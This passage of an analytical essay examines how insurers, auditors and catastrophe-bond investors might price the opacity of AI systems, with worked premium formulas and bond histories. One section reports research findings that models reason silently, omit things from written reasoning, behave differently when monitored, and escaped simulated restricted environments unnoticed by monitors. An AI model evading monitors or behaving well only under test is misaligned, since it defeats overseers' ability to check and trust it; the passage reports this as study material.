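The first three terms give the expected loss. Severity is what a failure costs, probability is the chance of a failure on each task, and exposure is the number of tasks. The next three terms adjust the expected loss up or down. The lead author works for AIUC, so he has a commercial interest in insurers accepting this kind of evidence.

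Underwriters can use test results instead of past claims to estimate the probability of a loss, which is why the report calls the results "quasi-actuarial data". In a performance evaluation, testers run the system on tasks like those it will face and count the failures. Suppose the refund agent makes a $2,000 mistake on six of 20,000 test tasks. The failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so the shop's expected loss is $6,000 a year, the same as before. If the insurer takes off 10% for good safeguards, adds 20% because many customers share the model, and wants a 10% profit margin, the premium is $6,000 × 0.9 × 1.2 / 0.9, or $7,200.

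Published benchmark scores would be a poor substitute for these tests. Risk & Insurance reports Gallagher Re's examples of leading models scoring about 95% on a scientific reasoning test and 98% on a programming test, and scores that high do little to help insurers distinguish between models. Developers also increasingly train models on benchmark material, so a high score may not mean the model is reliable in a shop. Better tests needn't be expensive. One broad set of evaluations cost just under $5,000 to run on Claude Opus 4.6, although tests tailored to each customer would cost more.

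Insurers can often estimate severity from losses that didn't involve AI, since a leaked customer database costs about the same whether or not an AI leaked it. Trout and colleagues would add red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do damage. They argue that if a system doesn't leak sensitive data under sustained attack, the worst plausible loss is much smaller. That seems too optimistic, because real attackers have more time than testers and can use methods invented after the tests. Red teaming also provides little evidence about the probability of a loss, because testers choose inputs that an ordinary customer might never send.

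Exposure is the easiest term to improve. Insurers usually estimate it from a firm's revenue, but a model provider could report how much the firm uses its agents, much as a device in a car reports mileage. Schneider and Szpruch's *The New Frontier* similarly suggests charging per decision or per call to the model. It also proposes classifying systems by autonomy and by how often their components change. The frequency of changes is useful to know because each one makes earlier tests less reliable.

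The multiplier for system features covers factors such as how much the agent can do without approval, who oversees it, and which safeguards it has. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear insurers, whose premiums vary by up to about 40% depending on engineers' reports, and cyber insurers, who give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. They also say underwriters should offer "meaningfully lower premiums" to customers that give evaluators deeper access. This discount is the closest the formula comes to a charge for opacity, but they don't suggest an amount.

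They model such discounts on a schedule that scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 on how well they can fight fires. Property insurers use the scores to set premiums. The schedule descends from one published in 1915, so insurers have had a century of fires to learn which features matter. A similar score for AI agents would at first rely on informed guesses about which features matter.

The loading for shared models is the least developed part. Three providers account for more than 80% of business use of large AI models, and Trout and colleagues say traditional methods are least helpful for this shared risk. They also think the risk of simultaneous losses is low or manageable for now, and recommend excluding losses that begin with a failure at the model provider. To enforce this exclusion, an insurer would have to rerun the prompts on the bare model, check what data the agent retrieved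 and examine the customer's own instructions. Without good logs, the insurer and the shop would argue over whose fault the failure was.

A multiplier may also be the wrong form for this loading, because a shop's premium would have to rise as other shops adopted the same agent. An underwriter can't work out that increase by testing the shop's system.

### From an agent's logs to a premium

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* estimates the loss from each job using a method called trace-economic underwriting. The method starts from a trace, a log of every action the agent took. Deleting a file could be harmless in a test environment and disastrous at a bank, even if the same model does it, so the method prices the combination of customer, task and trace.

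The method first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting. It then scores the action on five features: whether anyone can undo it, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when it came in the job, and how clearly the evidence would show that the agent caused any harm. The action's score is a weighted sum of the last four features, multiplied by its irreversibility, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The method combines the average score and the worst scores into a score for the whole job, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert that into a probability of failure. Multiplying this probability by the amount at stake gives the expected loss, before adjustments for policy terms such as the deductible and limit.

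In the paper's worked example, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates and then updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081, and updating the database without a trial run scores 0.621. The average over all ten actions is 0.070, so the job's score is

0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290.

The curve turns this into a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is that amount plus 5% of it, 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and a $50 fee, which comes to $12,324.

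Nobody would pay $12,324 to insure a single job with $29,200 at stake. The score would be more useful as a reason to pause the agent before it touched the database, since the paper assumes that a human review costs a software company about $80. The price is also sensitive to small choices in the formula. The example uses the single worst action for the second term, but elsewhere the paper averages the worst fifth of actions. Using that average here would lower the 0.621 to 0.351, the chance of failure to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

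The main result comes from 25,000 simulated jobs. When every customer paid the same price, the average pricing error was $17,700 per job, and low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000. When prices were based on traces, the average error fell to $569. But the simulation generated each trace from the job's true chance of failure, with a little random noise, so the traces were almost bound to reveal that chance.

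Real logs were much less informative. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the score had an AUC of 0.637, meaning that it would rank a failed job as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network did slightly better, at 0.676, but an insurer would struggle to explain prices based on it to customers.

The researchers also tested whether acting on the score could prevent losses. On 1,000 real coding logs, intervening in the riskiest 18.8% of jobs reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The researchers set the dollar amounts using their own rules, because no insurer has published claims data for AI agents. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but found the reasoning behind the loss fully convincing in only 54% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. The paper presents its results as evidence about which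 policies work better, rather than as final prices.

The method applies only to agents with a defined role and limited permissions. A refund agent does similar jobs every day, so its old logs are some evidence of how it will handle the next one. An agent that can do anything on a company's computers may face a situation unlike anything in its logs. A deployer can therefore make its agent easier to price by giving it fewer permissions.

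One part of the formula makes opaque agents cheaper to insure, as a bond that pays only on verified failures would. It multiplies the expected loss by a measure of how provable the agent's responsibility would be from the evidence. Poor logs therefore lower the premium and leave the customer with losses that nobody can prove the agent caused. An insurer could avoid this by making good logs a condition of cover.

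### Letting evidence outweigh the group rate

Schneider and Szpruch expect insurers to charge prohibitive prices for opaque or unaudited systems, or to refuse them. Actuaries have a gentler method called credibility, which combines evidence about one customer with the average for similar customers:

estimate = *Z* × own evidence + (1 − *Z*) × group rate

*Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of observations of the customer's own system, and *k* is the number of observations at which the system's own record counts as much as the group rate. In the standard theory, *k* is the typical variance that chance produces within one system, divided by the variance between systems. When systems in the group differ a lot, *k* is small and a system's own record soon outweighs the group rate.

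Suppose the insurer believes that untested refund agents leak a customer database once per 100,000 tasks on average, and sets *k* at 100,000. As before, a shop has 10,000 tasks a year and a leak costs $1 million, so the expected loss at the group rate is $100,000 a year. The table shows how independent tests would change the estimate.

| Independent tests | Leaks found | Z | Estimated leaks per 100,000 tasks | Expected loss per year |
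| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0 | 1.0 | $100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $50,000 |
| 400,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | $20,000 |
| 900,000 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $10,000 |
| 400,000 | 12 | 0.8 | 2.6 | $260,000 |

A safe but untested agent costs $80,000 a year more to insure than the same agent after 400,000 clean tests. That difference is a price for opacity, although the insurer never added a surcharge. It shrinks as evidence arrives, and the developer can't reduce it with a certificate or a policy document. The agent in the last row becomes more expensive to insure after testing because the tests show that it leaks, so the increase reflects danger rather than opacity.

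The group rate still has to be fair. If the insurer doubled the rate out of caution, it would estimate an untested agent's expected loss at $200,000, and half of that would in effect be a surcharge. The surcharge would fall to $20,000 after 400,000 clean tests, so even an overcautious group rate gives developers a good reason to seek tests.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as an observation. If the insurer counts a simulated task as only a tenth of a real one, 400,000 clean tests count as 40,000, *Z* falls to 0.29 and the expected loss is about $71,000. The insurer may learn little more from testing 50 situations 8,000 times each than from testing each once. A new version of the model should also reduce *n*, perhaps to zero. According to an essay on climate risk from the Society of Actuaries (2026), credibility assumes the future will look like a weighted average of the past. That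 is a strong assumption for a model that its developer updates every month.

### What could an auditor conclude?

The weight of a test depends partly on what the testers could see. The table gives a rough guide to three kinds of access.

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What the auditor may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box: sending inputs and reading outputs | How often the system fails on the tested tasks | Failures that need unusual inputs, and anything the developer conceals |
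| Logs of tests or real use | What the system did, and often what caused a loss | Behaviour that hasn't happened yet or that the logs don't record |
| Internal: the model's parameters, calculations and training records | Signs of hidden abilities, and how the model behaves after modification | The meaning of much of what happens inside the model |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that a useful audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. An auditor can put the same question to an AI system thousands of times, which would be impossible with a human recruiter. The paper also says that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but that holds only if customers get the version the auditor tested and the system doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

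*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues the opposing case. With internal access, auditors can search much more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, and can retrain a copy of the model to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. The two papers are compatible, because a minimum may not be enough. Black-box tests and logs are probably adequate for pricing the refund agent's everyday mistakes. An underwriter should give them less weight when assessing the risk of a rare disaster, or a model that might be hiding something.

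The AI Assurance Levels combine these kinds of access into a scale. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at the audit institute AVERI, describe what an auditor could find at each level. At the first level, auditors run black-box tests, some with the safeguards switched off. These tests can reveal dangerous abilities, but the auditors take most of the developer's statements at face value. They might conclude that three weeks of tests found no evidence of a particular danger.

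At the second level, auditors see samples of the training and testing logs, repeat some of the developer's own evaluations and use the model's internals to look for behaviour that would distort the results. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers get. This would catch a developer that published only its best results, but not one that was carefully hiding a second system. At the third level, auditors have full internal access to every model and monitor the company for years. At the fourth, they assume that the developer is trying to cheat, so they also check the hardware and make unannounced inspections.

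These levels suit a charge for opacity because they measure how much an outsider can rely on an audit's conclusion, rather than how safe the system is. An underwriter could use them to decide how much weight to give each test. Suppose a clean test counts as a quarter of an observation at the first level and half at the second. After 400,000 clean tests, the refund agent's expected loss per shop would be $50,000 at the first level and about $33,000 at the second. If the stricter audit cost the developer an extra $500,000, it would pay for itself once about 30 shops used the agent.

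Nobody has the data to set those weights. The levels also apply to developers, while many insurance customers are deployers. A shop that deploys an agent would need its own measure, such as the share of the agent's actions that it logs or that a person can reverse.

A developer could give auditors everything they asked for and still have a model that they can't understand well. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body whose *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. An underwriter would ideally have a score for both access and monitorability, but the methods for measuring monitorability are new.

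### Models that evaluators can't reach

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model called Mythos only to a vetted group of technology, finance and security organisations. Gallagher Re's Pocock calls this restricted distribution and considers it a fourth category of model, alongside open-source, open-weight and proprietary ones. In a report that June, Gallagher Re argued that if independent evaluators can't test the most capable models, insurers will be pricing uncertainty instead of risk. Pocock told Rosanes that insurers might then treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. That would push more customers towards the same few models and increase the danger of simultaneous losses.

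Anthropic had a good reason for the restriction. Mythos can find weaknesses in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026), the company warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Pocock accepts that the concern about misuse is real. By late June the US government had also ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos by foreign nationals, which would have shut out an evaluator in London. A surcharge on restricted models could therefore penalise a developer for being careful or for obeying an order.

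A developer can withhold a model from the public and still let some evaluators test it. UK AISI had already tested Mythos and published its findings in April. Gallagher Re wants insurers to have wider independent access than this (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). UK AISI's tests measured how well Mythos could attack computer systems, which helps an insurer assess the risk from hackers but not how often the model would mishandle a refund.

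Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors secure access, such as having them work on the developer's premises or use monitored computers. Companies considering a merger already use similar arrangements to examine each other's secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have also tried software that lets evaluators test a model without either side seeing the other's confidential material, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

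An underwriter needs failure rates on relevant tasks from a source it trusts. It doesn't need to know how to exploit the software weaknesses that Mythos finds. The price should therefore depend on whether qualified evaluators could test the model and report those rates, rather than on whether the model is publicly available. The security argument for restricting access to Mythos may also weaken quickly. Gallagher Re notes that UK AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is publicly available, comparable to Mythos on the same tests of cyberattack ability.

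### When a clean test means less

All these methods assume that a system behaves in real use roughly as it does in tests, which is becoming harder to take for granted. On December 2, 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, says that some are weakening faster than expected. An earlier UK AISI study, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

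Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors often read it for signs of trouble. The newest models can solve much harder problems without writing anything down, and are better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers found that improvements in a model's basic training increase its ability to reason silently, and that later training can increase its control over what it writes. They expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

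UK AISI also asked models to escape from simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that one recent model escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts in the weakest environment, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The testers had switched off its safeguards. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

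The most important finding for pricing is that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. If a model can recognise a test, more tests of the same kind won't solve the problem. *Z* in the credibility formula would still approach 1 as tests accumulated, so the insurer would become increasingly confident in a price that could be far too low.

Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 5% chance that the refund agent behaves well only in tests and would leak ten times per 100,000 tasks in real use. That possibility adds $50,000 to a shop's expected annual loss, however many tests the agent passes. After 900,000 clean tests, the expected loss would be about $60,000 instead of $10,000. A developer could reasonably object that the 5% is a guess, but the insurer has no test that would rule out this behavior.

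Real use could rule out that leak rate fairly quickly. If 100 shops used the agent, they would give it about 83,000 tasks a month, and an agent that leaked that often would cause about eight leaks. A month without any would be strong evidence that the agent leaks less often, provided that the shops' logs were good enough to reveal a leak. It would be much weaker evidence against misbehavior that occurs only in rare circumstances, and the insurer would have to start counting again when the developer changed the model. The insurer would also have to cover those first 100 shops before it had the evidence, so it might begin with low coverage limits and raise them as the clean logs accumulated.

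## Could investors in catastrophe bonds price opacity?

When an insurer sets low limits on its coverage of an unfamiliar AI system, someone else has to bear the largest losses. Buyers of catastrophe bonds, mostly specialist funds that invest for pension funds and other institutions, might take on some of those losses. They would have to decide what yield to demand for a risk they couldn't inspect, and that yield might serve as a price for opacity.

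Trout and colleagues list catastrophe bonds among the instruments that insuring extreme AI risks may require, alongside a mutual insurer for developers and government backstops. So far, these bonds have been linked to AI mostly through its physical infrastructure. ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* (2026) describes bonds that fill gaps in cover for data centres, which has little to do with how a model behaves.

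### How the money moves

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover for three years. As the sponsor, or buyer of the protection, it sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company licensed to sell insurance. The vehicle sells $100 million of bonds to investors and holds the proceeds as collateral in safe short-term investments. Each year the developer pays the vehicle a premium of, say, 9%, or $9 million. The investors' coupon is that premium plus the interest on the collateral.

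If the disaster described in the trigger happens, the vehicle pays out some or all of the collateral, and investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their $100 million back after three years. Pain (2024) explains in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* that the money is there from the start, so nobody depends on the sponsor staying solvent. But the cover usually works only once, so after a full payout the developer has no protection until it sells another bond.

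Investors judge the premium, or spread, against the expected loss. If a modelling firm estimates that they will lose 2% of their money in an average year, a 9% spread is 4.5 times the expected loss, a ratio called the bond's multiple. Any charge for doubt about the 2% estimate would be part of the other seven percentage points.

### What would release the money?

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, a 2026 essay by Reti and Weil in AI Frontiers, compares three kinds of trigger for AI catastrophe bonds. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each on a developer that withholds information from outsiders.

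| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness | Effect of the developer's secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damages awarded by a court | Matches legal liability closely | Takes years | Fewer provable claims, so investors accept a lower coupon |
| A measured event | Pays quickly | The event may not match the harm | Small if outsiders hold the data, large if only the developer does |
| Losses across the industry | Nobody has to identify the firm at fault | Someone must still decide which losses AI caused | Shared with every other developer |

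Court awards are the most worrying trigger because, like a liability bond that pays only on verified failures, they reward poor records. Suppose a disaster large enough to use up the whole bond has a 2% chance of happening each year, and victims could prove the developer's responsibility 60% of the time with good logs and 30% of the time without them. The expected annual loss is then 1.2% of the bond with good logs and 0.6% without. If the coupon is five times the expected loss, a developer with good logs pays 6% and one without them pays 3%, a saving of $3 million a year on a $100 million bond.

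A bond that pays out on a measured event avoids this problem if the measurements come from outside the company. In 2024 the reinsurer Hannover Re sold a small bond, worth $13.75 million, that pays according to how long parts of a major American cloud service are down. Anyone who uses the service can see an outage. Reti and Weil's example for AI is a system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources by itself, but the developer's own logs may be the only evidence of that.

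An industry-wide trigger removes the argument over which company was to blame, but it weakens each developer's incentive to be less secretive. If five developers share the cost of a bond equally, each bears only a fifth of any increase in the coupon that its own secrecy causes. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court later confirms liability. That would protect the money during the case, but a developer with poor logs would still benefit if the court found too little evidence to hold it liable.

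### A yield that rises with doubt

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, offer a formal model in which investors demand more from a less predictable system. The model reduces everything the system does to one number, its impact, which is negative when it does harm. Investors believe that the impact follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one. Its mean is μ and its spread is *s*. If the impact is at or below the trigger τ, investors lose everything. The probability of that is

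*p* = 1/(1 + exp((μ − τ)/*s*)).

An investor with one unit of money chooses between the bond and a safe asset that returns *r*. The bond returns *R* if nothing triggers it and zero if something does. The investor values a final wealth of *w* at 1 − exp(−*aw*), where a higher *a* means a stronger dislike of risk. Competition moves *R* to the level at which both choices are equally attractive:

1 − exp(−*ar*) = (1 − *p*)(1 − exp(−*aR*)).

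Solving this for *R* gives the return that the developer must offer:

*R* = −(1/*a*) ln(1 − (1 − exp(−*ar*))/(1 − *p*)).

The table takes *a* = 1, *r* = 1.04 (a safe return of 4%) and μ = 0.

| Spread *s* | Trigger τ | Chance of losing everything | Yield investors require | Yield if they didn't mind risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −5 | 0.7% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| 2 | −5 | 7.6% | 20.3% | 12.5% |
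| 2 | −6 | 4.7% | 13.5% | 9.2% |

The first two rows describe systems with the same average impact, but doubling the spread raises the yield by about 15 percentage points, or $15 million a year on a $100 million bond. Roughly half of this price on unpredictability compensates the investor for more frequent losses, and the rest for her dislike of risk. The second half is probably too large, because the investor in the model puts all her money into one bond, while real funds hold many. Once *s* passes about 8.3, no yield is high enough to attract her, much as reinsurers decline risks they suspect they don't understand.

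Unpredictability in this model covers both danger and opacity. The spread could be 2 because the system is erratic, or because a steady system looks erratic to people who can't examine it. Investors charge both developers a yield of 20.3%, but only the developer of the steady system can reduce it by letting investors examine the system.

Papyshev and colleagues conclude that disclosure lowers the yield whenever the average impact is above the trigger. This assumes that disclosure narrows the spread of possible impacts without changing their average. Suppose instead that investors start with the 7.6% chance of losing everything, and that a test is equally likely to reveal a true chance of 0.7% or 14.5%. The yield would then be either 5.2% or about 41%, for an average of 23%, which is higher than the 20.3% the developer would pay without the test. A developer might therefore prefer not to run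 the test even if it didn't suspect a problem.

A bigger problem is that *s* describes what investors believe. If impressive paperwork persuades them that *s* is 1 when it is really 2, they accept 5.2% for a bond with a 7.6% chance each year of wiping them out, and on average they lose almost 3% of their money. They might not notice for a long time, because there is a 79% chance that three years pass without a payout, which would make the paperwork look accurate.

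Papyshev and colleagues rely on accredited auditors to prevent this and suggest ways to keep them independent. But they accept that auditors can't predict what an AI system will do and would mainly certify that the developer manages its risks well. Such a certificate is better evidence of the developer's procedures than of *s*.

The third row shows another way to reduce the yield without making the system any safer or easier to check. Moving the trigger from −5 to −6, so that only a worse disaster counts, cuts the yield from 20.3% to 13.5%. Papyshev and colleagues want each developer to define its own trigger, and expect investors to punish definitions that are too narrow or vague. Investors dislike vague triggers because they can't tell when they will lose money, but they benefit from narrow ones. Narrow triggers hurt future victims, who have no part in the sale, so a regulator would probably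 have to write the trigger or at least set a minimum standard.

### Adding a safety index

Reti and Weil propose that each developer pay a base coupon plus a surcharge that varies with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of the developer's safety practices and controls. On $100 million of cover, a surcharge of two percentage points would cost $2 million a year. Reti runs a start-up that quantifies AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers author page, so he has a commercial interest in this kind of measurement.

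The index could add a surcharge for opacity if missing evidence counted against a developer, but the essay gives no formula for it. According to the essay, investors would buy the bonds only if developers published risk metrics and accepted outside audits. A developer that refused an audit therefore couldn't sell the bond and would never pay the surcharge.

The proposed coupon is 10% to 14%, which is the expected loss of 2% a year plus four to six times that amount. The market usually counts the expected loss as part of the multiple, so a multiple of four to six would give a coupon of only 8% to 12%. The essay's coupon is equivalent to a market multiple of five to seven.

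That range is believable for a risk as well understood as cyber insurance. Artemis, a trade publication that tracks these bonds, reported in *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far* that the riskiest part of a $300 million bond sold by the insurer Beazley in late 2025 had an expected loss of 2.05% and a spread of 10.5%. But investors in cyber bonds can use specialist loss models and the insurer's own data. Beazley's 2024 bonds had an average multiple of almost 11, which would mean a coupon of over 20% at an expected loss of 2%.

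The 2% is a guess. If investors thought the figure was 5%, a multiple of five to seven would put the coupon at 25% to 35%.

The size of the bond depends on another guess, that each of five large developers would pay about $10 million a year. Their combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million of collateral at a coupon of 14%, $500 million at 10%, and only $140 million to $200 million at 25% to 35%. The amount of cover therefore depends on what developers are willing to spend, not on how much damage they could do. If all five shared one pool, a disaster at one could also leave the other four without cover.

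Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk would seem to be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Past bonds give some reason to doubt that inference.

### What investors have charged before

| Bond | Size | Expected loss per year | Coupon or spread | Multiple | Points above expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit Suisse operational risk, 2016 | CHF 220m | 0.15–0.2% | 4.5–5.5% | Over 20 | 4–5 |
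| World Bank pandemic, Class A, 2017 | $225m | 3.57% | 6.9% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| World Bank pandemic, Class B, 2017 | $95m | 7.74% | 11.5% | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Beazley cyber, three bonds, 2024 | $510m | 1.15% | 12.25% | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Beazley cyber, late 2025 | $300m | 1.39% | 8.83% | 6.8 | 7.4 |

The Credit Suisse bond comes closest to a bond on an opaque organisation's mistakes. It backed insurance for the bank's operational losses, including those from IT failures, fraud and accounting errors. Artemis' *Operational Re Ltd* records that the bank turned to investors after failing to find enough ordinary reinsurance. The bank hoped to sell CHF 630 million of bonds but sold CHF 220 million. Most specialist funds did not invest, and many of their managers called the risk hard or impossible to quantify (Artemis' *Operational Re, Credit Suisse’s op-risk cat bond, settles at CHF220m*).

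The multiple of over 20 is high partly because investors always want a few percentage points for tying up their money, even when the expected loss is tiny. Most of them responded to opacity by refusing to buy, which is more revealing than the multiple.

The bond could pay only if covered losses passed CHF 3.5 billion in a year, and no single event could trigger it. Credit Suisse sold three more over the next seven years. In 2021, while the third was outstanding, the bank lost about $5.5 billion when the investment firm Archegos collapsed, and the failure of the lender Greensill caused further trouble. Some of the notes fell to about 60 cents on the dollar because investors couldn't tell whether these counted as covered losses. The prospectus was about 400 pages long, and buyers had to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Woes Sink Catastrophe Bonds Tied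 to Bank’s Risks*.

Covered losses had never reached 4% of the level at which the riskiest notes would start to pay. Artemis' *No Archegos or Greensill exposure for Credit Suisse’s operational risk cat bonds* reports that investors got all their money back a year early. The market had priced opacity, but much of that opacity was in the contract. A weak sale or a falling price for an AI bond could likewise mean that the wording confused investors. The series ended after UBS took over Credit Suisse and didn't keep the insurance.

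The World Bank's pandemic bonds had the opposite problem. Anyone could read their trigger, but they paid out late. The trigger used case and death counts from the World Health Organization. For a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to pass, at least two countries had to have 20 deaths each, and cases in the covered countries had to be growing exponentially, among other conditions listed in the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). An Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo without triggering the bonds, because it didn't spread far or fast enough.

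Covid-19 triggered the World Bank's pandemic bonds, and the calculation agent confirmed this in a report dated April 16, 2020, more than five weeks after the WHO declared a pandemic. Class B investors lost everything and Class A investors lost a sixth of their money, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*. The bonds and some related swaps paid out $195.84 million, and donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums for them. The World Bank didn't issue a second round.

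*Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020) quotes Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, who argues that the bonds' triggers had to be late and complex to make a payout less likely. The model of AI risk bonds would predict such triggers when a sponsor wants a lower yield. Ivo Menzinger of the reinsurer Swiss Re replies that first attempts are never perfect and that arranging money in advance under fixed rules is still a good idea.

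The pandemic bonds were new and unusual, yet investors accepted multiples below two. The first bonds to cover only wildfires, in 2018, also carried only a small extra charge. Pain suggests that investors thought they understood what drives wildfire losses. Novelty alone therefore doesn't explain the high price of cyber bonds. Investors in the first cyber bonds worried about the loss models and about differences in how policies defined a covered attack. When a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024, some investors were surprised to learn that accidents could be covered, although the losses were unlikely to trigger any of the bonds.

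Cyber bonds have since become cheaper for their sponsors. Beazley's multiples fell from 10.5–11.3 on two 2024 issues to 5.1–8.5 in late 2025. The rating agency AM Best thinks this may be due less to fading novelty than to sponsors' openness about their portfolios, models and pricing (Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*). If so, it is the best evidence that investors in catastrophe bonds reward transparency. The spread above expected loss fell by about 3.7 points between Beazley's 2024 bonds and the later one, which saves about $11 million a year on $300 million, and a third of that would pay for a good audit.

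But openness can't explain the whole fall. When Beazley issued its first publicly reported bond for the wider market, it gave investors results from two modelling firms that had both seen its detailed data, and it still paid a high price. Investors also had plenty of money to place in 2025. Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded* puts the average multiple for all catastrophe bonds at just 2.44 in the last quarter of that year. Testing the theory would require comparing two similar cyber sponsors, one open and one closed, and nobody has done that.

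### Would the bonds be worth buying or selling?

Setting aside money equal to the whole amount of cover looks a lot like self-insurance. An insurer with many independent customers can promise far more than it holds, but a bond with $100 million of cover needs $100 million in the account. Papyshev and colleagues reply that pooling works badly for rare AI disasters anyway, and that full collateral guarantees payment when an insurer might be bankrupt. Investors also pool some of the risk themselves by holding bonds on hurricanes, earthquakes and AI together.

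This is a reasonable defence for a small developer. A large one has less reason to pay $12 million a year for $100 million of cover when it could set aside its own money. It might sell a bond mainly because a regulator required one, which Reti and Weil suggest as a possible condition for a licence.

An AI disaster would probably also drive down AI shares, so investors would lose on their bonds and their shares at once. Hurricanes rarely do this, which is a large part of the appeal of ordinary catastrophe bonds. The pandemic bonds lost value as markets fell in 2020, and one fund manager who had bought them told Alloway that his firm would probably have bought a new series only if it excluded Covid-19. Reti and Weil suggest that investors in AI catastrophe bonds could also bet against technology shares. But that bet would lose money whenever those shares rose, and investors would want a higher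 coupon to compensate. Transparent and opaque developers alike would pay this extra amount.

An AI disaster is also harder to define than an earthquake. Readers of the essay in the AI Frontiers newsletter asked what would happen if an AI tricked a person into helping it, if the person helped willingly, or if systems from several developers worked together. A bond triggered by the harm alone, such as a power cut of a certain size, would avoid these questions, but it would also pay out for disasters that had nothing to do with AI. Investors would charge for those too, so the coupon would become a poor guide to any one model.

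Data are also scarce. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires most insurers to estimate what they would lose. The exercise costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. A version for AI would help investors judge how large a loss could be, but not how likely the disaster was, and most of the opacity is about likelihood.

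Finally, the market would be small compared with the possible losses. In one scenario for the terrorism programme, an attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion of losses. The $500 million at the top of Reti and Weil's initial estimate would cover about 0.2% of that. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. By comparison, the main market for cyber catastrophe bonds had reached only $1.235 billion by the end of 2025, three years after the first deals. It is still growing, and in November 2026 Beazley sought at least $200 million more (Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026)).

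A catastrophe bond can produce a useful price even if it is far too small to pay for a catastrophe. If a closed developer's $50 million bond yielded five percentage points more than a similar bond with identical triggers from an open developer, insurers and regulators would learn something from the gap. But the higher yield would cost the closed developer only $2.5 million a year. Reti and Weil say that large developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on safety research and compliance. The price would therefore have little effect on them unless insurers or regulators used it to set much larger charges.

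## Should developers have to post a bond or prove they can pay?

Catastrophe bonds are voluntary, and developers would probably sell too few to cover much of the harm they could cause. A regulator could instead require each developer to hold a minimum amount of assets, buy insurance or post a liability bond. The main economic argument for such requirements is that a firm can't lose more than it has.

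Suppose a developer has $1 billion in assets, and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year. But the developer can pay at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes how a firm in this position may take too little care and may go ahead with an activity that does more harm than good. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

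Suppose also that each $35 million a year spent on safety halves the chance of the disaster. The first halving saves the developer only $5 million on average, so it spends nothing. The table shows what it would do if it had more to lose.

| What the developer could lose | Yearly safety spending | Chance of disaster | Safety spending plus expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1bn | $0 | 1% | $500m |
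| $10bn | $35m | 0.5% | $285m |
| $20bn | $70m | 0.25% | $195m |
| $50bn | $105m | 0.125% | $168m |

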